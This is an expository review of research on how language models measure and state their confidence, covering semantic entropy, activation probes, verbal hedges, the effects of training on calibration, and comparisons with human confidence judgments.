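A researcher who can't see a model's probabilities can still ask it the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Suppose 20 runs produce "Canberra" nine times, "The capital is Canberra" five times, "Sydney" four times and "Melbourne" twice. The most common exact wording appears in only 45% of runs. If the researcher groups answers by meaning, usually with another language model's help, 14 of the 20 answers, or 70%, agree on Canberra.

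Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over these groups:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The entropy is zero if all 20 answers mean the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread across groups. For shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, it is 1.16 bits. Counting the two ways of saying Canberra as different answers would have raised it to 1.81 bits, making the model look more uncertain than it is. Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question as a whole, so a run that produces "Sydney" gets the same value as one that produces "Canberra".

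The main weakness of agreement is that a model can be consistently wrong. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, a set of trivia questions ten times each. Among the questions it never got right, it gave several different wrong answers to some and kept giving the same wrong answer to others. Low entropy doesn't distinguish a repeated wrong answer from reliable knowledge. Koriat's participants had the same problem with deceptive questions.

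Agreement also depends on how much randomness the researcher allows in picking tokens. If the software always takes the most probable token, all 20 answers will normally be identical, even when other tokens were almost as probable.

### Probes of internal activity

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier or formula trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model's answer will be right. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe's output depends on how far the current activations lie along that direction.

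Miao and Ungar trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They ran each question 50 times to measure how often the model answered correctly. The probes predicted this share from the activations at the end of the question, before the model started to answer. The best probe for Qwen2.5-7B explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, although the prompt never mentioned confidence.

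In the Canberra example, a probe might give 60%. Getting that number requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers, and the probe may be less accurate on questions unlike those. The 60% is also the researcher's prediction, and the model may not use the same information when it states its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found places in Gemma where a probe could predict whether the answer was correct, but changing the activations there had no effect on stated confidence.

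### The number the model writes

Stated confidence is the easiest figure to get, because any chatbot will give one when asked. But that figure can reflect how often certain numbers appear in text, as well as how likely the answer is to be right.

Language models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of its responses but was right in only 79% of those cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right in 85% of those cases.

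People also round when they state their confidence. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), listeners treat multiples of five as approximate, so "65%" suggests less precision than "52%". A model that rounds may have picked up this convention from people. The researchers also found that some confidence values are much more common than others in particular kinds of text. For example, "100%" is common in news articles, while "50%" is more common in books and Reddit comments. The values common in these texts also tended to be common in models' responses, but the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.47, and the researchers couldn't check whether the models had trained on those texts.

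When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' responses still clustered near the top. The models also still preferred round numbers on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model had a higher M-ratio than on the usual scale. The improvement was small for GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because Dai and Wang computed d′ from the model's confidence instead of from a choice between two alternatives, so their M-ratio isn't the one psychologists use.

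The social setting also affects a model's stated confidence. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while telling them to play different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied drastically between roles. These are older models, and newer ones may vary less.

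A badly calibrated number can still contain useful information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues found an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence, against 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities, which they had already corrected using a separate set of questions. When they applied a similar correction to stated confidence, replacing each level with the accuracy observed at that level, its ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. Each measure also helped predict, partly independently of the other, when a model would decline to answer, so the stated number isn't just a rounded version of the token probability.

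### How the model computes the number

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model could work out its confidence then by looking back at the question and answer, or it could retrieve something like a confidence estimate that it had already computed while processing the answer. Kumaran and colleagues designed their experiments on Gemma to test which of these happens.

They focused on two tokens, the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the confidence rating. This type of language model can only use earlier tokens, so at the line break it has no information that a request for confidence is coming. If activations there affect the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to confidence before the request.

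The activations did affect the stated confidence. In one experiment, the researchers took the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question and put them into the same position in a high-confidence question. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions caused little drop, so the fall wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. Changes at the line break had the largest effect in layers 21 to 25, and changes at the colon in layers 30 to 35, which fits the idea that the information forms at the line break and moves to the colon.

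To test whether the colon gets this information directly from the line break, the researchers blocked its access to particular earlier tokens. Blocking access to an irrelevant token changed the rating in around 10% of cases, and blocking access to the question and answer changed it about as often. Blocking access to the line break changed it in about 21%. So the information stored at the line break matters, but most ratings stayed the same without direct access to it. With a longer prompt, blocking access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information had reached the colon through the many tokens in between.

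Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the stored information was simply the token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the stored signal is more accurate, because some of the extra variation could come from habits unrelated to correctness. On these questions, stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones slightly less well than token probability did.

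Miao and Ungar conclude that the models they tested have information about how likely they are to be right but fail to use it when stating their confidence. They trained a second set of probes to predict stated confidence, and compared the direction these found with the direction that predicted accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen's model.

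The confidence direction influences what the models write. When the researchers added it to Mistral's activations, average stated confidence on mathematics problems rose from 65% to 99%, and when they subtracted it, the average fell to 23%. They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and pushed stated confidence towards it. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033, and Qwen's from 0.360 to 0.107. This shows that the activations contain enough information for much better calibration. However, the researchers trained the probe on their answer key, so the models didn't achieve this improvement on their own.

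Perpendicular directions are also weaker evidence of unrelated signals than they may seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity near zero only means that the directions are no more alike than chance. They can still carry related signals if the activations tend to move along both at once. The similarity also depends on how the directions are found, and it reached +0.26 when Miao and Ungar found them by comparing average activations on high and low cases.

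That figure came from a prompt that asked the model to rate its chance of solving a problem, but not to solve it. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were strongly opposed. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activations before the model wrote anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. The instruction to solve the problem may have.

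The two groups' findings are easier to reconcile because they studied different judgments. Gemma rated an existing answer, while Miao and Ungar's models mostly predicted their success on a problem they hadn't attempted. A model could be fairly good at the first and poor at the second. Miao and Ungar also tested only models with 7 or 8 billion adjustable numbers, and acknowledge that larger ones may work differently.

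Part of the mechanism determines whether a model answers at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal features, active by default, that favour declining to answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. For an invented name, the default features stay active and the model declines to answer. The circuit fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write, because recognising his name had suppressed the features that favour declining.

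### What "probably" means to a model

Models often express confidence with phrases such as "probably" or "I think", which are vague even between people. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on the subject. When an illness is described as "possible", people take it to be more likely if it is serious than if it is mild, even when the two are equally common.

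A model's hedging phrases could still be useful if it used them consistently, even if people use them differently. If "perhaps" always went with 80% confidence, users could learn to read it as 80%. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models were consistent in this way, using 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer and hedge where it was uncertain, then sampled more answers to the same questions. They measured the model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of these additional answers that didn't contradict it. For each phrase, such as "probably", they averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained it to get a numerical value for that model on that set of questions.

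These values were fairly stable within a set of questions. When the researchers estimated a phrase's value from some questions and used it to predict internal confidence on others in the same set, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who has learned how much internal confidence GPT-5's "probably" indicates on trivia therefore can't assume that it indicates the same amount on science questions.

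The values of the phrases also varied little. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was typically between 8% and 29% of their average. For GPT-5 it was 16%, so if its phrases averaged 0.80, most would be within about 0.13 of that.

Most models seemed to rank phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of that consistency came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of any hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception and stayed at about 0.78. For most of the models with reported results, then, a user learns more from whether the model hedges at all than from which hedge it chooses. The study measured internal confidence by agreement among answers, so even a model that used "certainly" with perfect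 consistency could use it on a question it gets wrong every time.

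## How training improves or damages calibration

The first phase of a language model's training favours accurate probabilities, but post-training often doesn't, and it can turn a fairly well-calibrated model into one that answers almost everything with near certainty. Some newer training methods reward accurate confidence directly. They work well on familiar questions but less well on unfamiliar ones.

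### Why next-token prediction favours honest probabilities

The Brier score favours honest confidence estimates because its expected value is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, a stated confidence of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a stated confidence of 100%.

Next-token prediction uses a different score, the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Say a phrase in the training text continues with one particular token a share p of the time, and the model gives that token a probability f. The expected loss is

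L(f) = −p log f − (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The slope of the expected log loss is (f − p)/(f(1 − f)), which is negative when f is below p and positive when f is above it, so the log loss is also lowest at f = p. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A model that gave the token 100% would have an infinite loss the first time a different token appeared.

But these probabilities describe text, which can be wrong. If 30% of the sentences that name Australia's capital wrongly name Sydney, the model gets its best score by giving Sydney a 30% probability.

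Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that even a model trained on error-free text should produce falsehoods. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is perfectly calibrated. But the software has to pick one, so the reader sees only a definite date, which has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

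The proof treats writing as at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model produces errors then has a lower limit:

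error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ measures the model's miscalibration at that threshold. For birthdays, the middle term is small because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If δ is small too, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must often write false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this phase should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would fall below this minimum error rate, but it would predict text very badly.

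### What post-training changes

The GPT-4 Technical Report, published by OpenAI in 2023, contains a well-known example of post-training damaging calibration. Before post-training, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often those options were right, but the match was clearly worse afterward.

A simple example shows how this can happen when the reward depends only on correctness. Suppose that on some type of question, a model's first choice is right 70% of the time, its second 20% and its third 10%, and that its token probabilities match these rates exactly. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. If it always gives its first choice, it will be right 70% of the time. Moving probability to the first choice raises the average reward, so training pushes that choice's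 probability towards 100%, even though it is still right only 70% of the time.

Post-training may do less harm to discrimination. Cacioli also compared Llama 3 models before and after post-training, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Skill and metacognitive sensitivity (d′ and meta-d′) were nearly the same in both versions, but the M-ratio was slightly lower after post-training, mainly on science questions. Cacioli suspects that training on human ratings caused the drop, but the two versions differ in other ways too. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect of post-training isn't yet well established.

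### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the problem on how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, which is never worse than declining to answer. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

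Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others right. The first model answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right on average, and scores 70. It ranks higher despite giving 30 wrong answers.

Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, sets out a remedy in a talk with the same title as the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero, but a wrong answer now costs points, and the cost depends on how confident the tester wants the model to be before it answers. If that threshold is t and the penalty is k, answering should break even when p = t:

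t − (1 − t)k = 0, so k = t/(1 − t)

At this penalty, answering pays only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The model that guesses on 40 questions would now score 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that declines would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues want this kind of change in the main tests that developers compete on. They think adding a few tests for hallucination would make little difference while the main ones still reward guessing.

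The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from such tests. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that several common post-training methods reduce some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions.

Counting only right answers explains why models guess better than it explains why they are overconfident. A model that writes "3 July, but I'm only 5% sure" gets the same mark as one that writes "3 July, certainly", so something else must push stated confidence up. The survey by Liu and colleagues mentions one possible cause, training data in which failures and expressions of uncertainty are rare. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't fully fix stated confidence either, because it only gives the model a reason to know which side of the threshold it is on. With a threshold of 75%, the model gains nothing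 from being able to tell a 76% chance from a 99% chance.

### Putting a scoring rule in the reward

A developer who wants accurate numbers can reward them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write out its reasoning, its answer and a confidence, and gave it the reward

reward = c − (f − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f is the stated confidence. The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score.

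The model can make the second term zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, but its total reward is then also zero. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, for example, gets 0.36 on average.

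Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With log loss instead of squared error, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct would receive an average reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model could get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the method works with bounded scoring rules, provided they are scaled suitably against the reward for correctness.

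The researchers tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and in two thirds of cases the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones. They compared three versions of the model: the original, one trained with a reward for correctness only, and one trained with the combined reward. They also tested all three on six other sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

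| | Original | Correctness reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, training task | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, other tasks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

For the model trained with the correctness reward, accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on the training task and almost exactly 100% on the others, as we would expect if the model claimed to be about 100% sure of every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with this. Its ECE on the training task still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because it got more answers right. On the other tasks, where accuracy barely changed, its ECE got worse.

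The stated confidence of the model trained for correctness didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but the average probability of its answer's tokens still did. That average had an AUROC of 0.72 on the training task, slightly better than the 0.69 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the combined reward. The token probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning.

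The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated miscalibration on the training task. On other tasks, it lowered ECE to 0.21, which is a big improvement but still a large error. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a similar limit when they trained people, whose gains carried over only partly to new tasks. The training task may also have been favourable, because a model can notice a missing paragraph by reading the prompt but has no similar way to notice that something it learned is false.

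Damani and colleagues got a smaller gain on mathematics, where the ECE was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the correctness reward. When they first showed the model examples of written uncertainty analysis, calibration improved further, but accuracy on unrelated tasks fell significantly. They suspect that the examples made the model lose some of what it had learned.

### Matching accuracy or matching internal uncertainty

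Damani and colleagues compared the model's confidence with an answer key. Training could instead compare it with the model's own internal uncertainty, which researchers usually estimate from how often the model's answers agree across repeated runs. These two targets can conflict. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in 20 out of 20 runs and says it is 100% sure, it is reporting its internal state correctly even though every answer is wrong.

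In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use "factual calibration" to mean that a model's expressed confidence matches its accuracy, and "faithful calibration" to mean that it matches the model's internal uncertainty. They mainly aim to improve faithful calibration. A faithfully calibrated model won't sound sure about an answer that it would change on the next run. This is useful, although a stable answer can still be wrong.

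In their method, the model writes several responses to each question and gives a confidence score for every sentence. The researchers estimate its internal confidence in each sentence by checking how consistent the sentence is with the other responses. The reward is higher when the stated and estimated confidence are close, and also includes terms for correctness, factual calibration and format. Training reinforces the responses that score above the average for their group.

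The metacognitive feedback comes from a further question. The model predicts what share of its confidence numbers are close to its internal confidence, and the researchers compare this prediction with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than its group's average, the method multiplies the part of the training signal that comes from faithfulness by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model predicts its own faithfulness more accurately. If the model predicts that 90% of its numbers are faithful and only 50% are, Z is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84. A perfect prediction would make the multiplier 2. The feedback therefore favours responses that are both faithful and accurately judged by the model.

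The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. Their measure of faithfulness has a maximum of 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.60 before training, 0.77 after ordinary reinforcement without the multiplier and 0.84 with the multiplier. Qwen3-8B scored 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83, so on average it improved only with the multiplier. When a second model rewrote the numbers as phrases such as "it is likely that", the scores with the multiplier stayed above 0.8. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with a special prompt but no training for the purpose.

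Llama's results also show that a training method can do better on one kind of calibration and worse on the other. The multiplier made Llama's stated confidence more faithful, but its internal confidence predicted correctness less well than after ordinary reinforcement, with a Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.20. Both scores were better than the original model's 0.33.

### What models learn when they train on their own accuracy

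Developers who want factual calibration may still face this conflict when they train a model on its actual accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten small open models this way and found that, on unfamiliar topics, the models' confidence still mostly followed answer agreement.

They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without writing out any reasoning. This allowed the researchers to compute everything from the probabilities of the options. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option, and its agreement as

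agreement = 1 − H/log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Agreement is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its agreement is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

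Before training, the researchers asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly. The correlation between its stated confidence and its accuracy averaged only 0.04. They then trained the models, together with a probe on their internal activity, to predict accuracy before answering. On topics held out of the training, the correlation rose to 0.73, and it improved for every model on every set of questions. Part of that rise may come from the change of method, since the models stated their confidence in writing before training, but the probe produced the estimates afterward.

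But in one training run, the probe's confidence followed agreement (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and then tested on held-out topics. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the level of pure chance, although its accuracy on many questions was lower than that.

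Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with the same model's confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with agreement (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the held-out questions were from the training questions. The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, and the models had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were further from anything in the training.

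Several checks support this explanation. When models trained on arithmetic took science or medical questions, their confidence followed agreement more closely than accuracy. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the less similar a question was to the training set, the more closely confidence followed agreement rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49). The models learned to follow agreement early in training, and learned their accuracy on particular kinds of questions later.

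The probe may simply have picked up agreement from the end of the network, where the model is about to output its probabilities. To check, the researchers trained new probes halfway through the network. These still followed agreement but mostly no longer followed accuracy in arithmetic.

Yax and colleagues interpret agreement as first-person information, which a model can use for any question. They liken a model's knowledge of its accuracy on particular topics to third-person information, which an observer could learn from the model's results. On their account, a firmly held false belief produces the same internal signal as a true one, so training can't easily teach a model to detect errors it makes consistently.

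On the science and medical questions, the correlation with agreement was on average only 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy, and trained confidence would still be a useful warning for most errors. It is weakest on consistent errors, which a user also can't catch by asking again. The study does not establish whether larger models, or models that reason before answering, do better.

People show a similar pattern. Yax and colleagues compare their result with a 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in what they perceive follows the consistency of their judgments more closely than the accuracy, though they note that the two studies define consistency differently. Koriat's participants, whom Yax and colleagues don't discuss, were also more confident in general-knowledge answers they gave consistently, and were misled by questions on which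 most people make the same mistake.

### Whether reasoning improves confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) found that models that reason before answering were better calibrated than other models, and that their calibration improved as the chain of thought went on. Qwen3, which can run with or without extended reasoning, was much better calibrated with it.

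To find out whether this required special training, Yoon and colleagues showed ordinary models three examples of slow, deliberate reasoning about trivia questions and had them reason the same way. The models' calibration improved on both sets of questions and on all three measures. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from slow thinking itself, and the result does suggest that models other than reasoning models can get it.

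According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, however, Sha and colleagues found that long chains of thought improved performance but made models worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In some model families, the smallest reasoning models did this better than the larger ones. Training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones also made them worse at it. Sha and colleagues suggest that a model's work is harder for it to evaluate when there are more intermediate steps.

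The study used only tasks that involve manipulating digits, which may explain much of the disagreement. On a trivia question, more thinking can bring up a rival answer, which is a good reason to be less sure. On a digit task, one slip in a long calculation can make the result wrong, and the later steps may look just as orderly as they would have without it.

The content of the reasoning probably matters as well as its length. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, the model trained only for correctness also reasoned before answering, but its stated confidence was unrelated to whether its answers were right. The model trained with the combined reward wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Damani and colleagues suggest that this analysis is one reason its confidence stayed more reliable on new tasks, along with others such as using one model for both the answer and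 the confidence.

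## People and models compared on the same kind of test

People and language models make some of the same errors when they state their confidence, but measured overconfidence depends heavily on the questions, so the best comparisons give both the same test. Two research groups have done this. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared chatbots with volunteers on five tasks, and Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, ran live trivia contests. Other researchers tested only models and took the human side from older studies with different questions. Michael and colleagues did so, as did Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*

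### How confidence responds to difficulty

The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on average, but not on every question set. On science trivia, they averaged 91% confidence and got 96% right. On the logic puzzles, they averaged 84% confidence and got 59% right.

Those puzzles were hard for only seven of the models, which got between 29% and 45% right. The other four got at least 95% right. Llama 3.1 70B was more confident than o3 (90% versus 82%) but got far fewer puzzles right (38% versus 97%).

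Their life-expectancy test, LifeEval, gives the model a person's sex, an age the person has already reached and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For a guess k and a margin r, the true probability of success is

p = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of then dying at that age, both taken from the life tables. On average, the models' confidence rose too little as the margin widened and the task got easier.

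Reasoning models did much better than the others. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. The researchers also measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. This slope is about 0 if confidence fully follows the true probability and about 1 if confidence doesn't change at all. It averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty, so its slope was almost exactly 1.

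Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 search the models' written reasoning for specific table values. It found strong evidence of them in over 70% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of o3's. But it found it in at most 0.3% of responses from the two Claude reasoning models, whose slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.33. So memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, although a model could use the tables without quoting them.

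Xu and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on physics, chemistry and biology questions at school, college and expert level. Asked for an answer and its confidence together, GPT-4o got 96% right on college biology, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. On expert chemistry, it got 35% right, with an ECE of 0.49. Xu and colleagues conclude that models' confidence is less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Their human data come from Don Moore and Paul Healy's 2008 study. They couldn't get the exact questions used in that study, so part of the difference between people and models may come from the questions.

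All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests 15 more recent leading models on 200 questions and grades them with the Brier score. Larger models and those that used more reasoning effort were generally better calibrated, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. Two models beat the human tester, but this was apparently a single person, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so those two models may just have known more answers.

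Several models in *ConfidenceBench* scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence. This doesn't necessarily mean they were poorly calibrated, because random guessing can earn a good Brier score. With four options, a guesser who always states 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. A model that gets 60% right and always states 60% is just as well calibrated and answers far more questions correctly, but its score is 0.24, which is worse.

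### Estimates before and after the task

Cash and colleagues compared American volunteers, recruited online, with chatbots on prediction tasks. In the first study, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the results of professional football games. People got 60.6% right and estimated afterwards that they would get 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. In the second study, 106 people, ChatGPT and Gemini predicted the winners of nine Oscars. People averaged 3.7 correct predictions and estimated 4.3, ChatGPT averaged 5.2 and estimated 5.8, and Gemini averaged 6.1 and estimated 6.1. Each chatbot did the football task only nine or ten times and the Oscars task 15 times, so small differences in these results are weak evidence.

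In the other three studies, people and chatbots estimated their total scores twice, once after a short practice round and again after the main task. In a game like Pictionary, 164 people and two chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. In a trivia game, 110 people and four chatbots judged whether 22 numbers were above or below a given value. One question was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. In the last study, 110 people and four chatbots answered 30 questions based on non-public data about an unnamed university.

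| Task | Respondent | Number right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
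| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini had the most extreme result on the sketches. It recognised about one in twenty, yet its estimate of how many it would get right rose from 10 before the task to 14 afterwards. ChatGPT recognised about as many as people did and gave a similar estimate beforehand, but raised its estimate by almost three sketches afterwards.

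Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn from doing a task and that the models largely don't. Much of the pattern could also come from a habit of revising estimates in one direction. People's average estimate of their score fell after each of the three tasks. On two tasks this brought the estimate closer to their average score, but on trivia the estimate fell below 11, the score they could expect from flipping a coin. The estimates of ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet rose every time, and Haiku's fell both times. Sonnet's calibration improved on trivia, where its first estimate was too low, and worsened on the university questions, where its first estimate was nearly right.

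The sketches provide better evidence that people learned something. The average distance between a person's estimate and their score, in either direction, fell from 2.95 to 2.36 sketches, a drop of 0.59. If everyone had lowered their estimate by 0.23, the average change, this distance could have fallen by at most 0.23. So people must have revised their estimates by different amounts, and those revisions brought the estimates closer to their own scores. They may still have learned more about how hard the sketches were for everyone than about how well they themselves had done.

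This average distance can also be nearly the same for respondents whose errors are very different. Before the trivia game, it was 3.5 questions for people and 3.4 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's estimates were nearly always too high, so a user could remove most of the error by subtracting three. People's estimates were about right on average, but many individual estimates were far too high or far too low, so no single correction would fix them. The human figure also comes from 110 different people, while ChatGPT's comes from 100 runs of one model, which tends to repeat itself.

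On the sketches, confidence in single answers was about equally informative for people and models. The AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. Gemini's confidence helped somewhat to identify its few correct guesses, even though its estimate of the total was far off. On trivia, people's AUROC was 0.50, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet scored between 0.57 and 0.65. But people got only 52% of the trivia questions right, barely more than chance. AUROC tends to rise with skill, so ChatGPT and Sonnet may have scored higher here only because they knew more.

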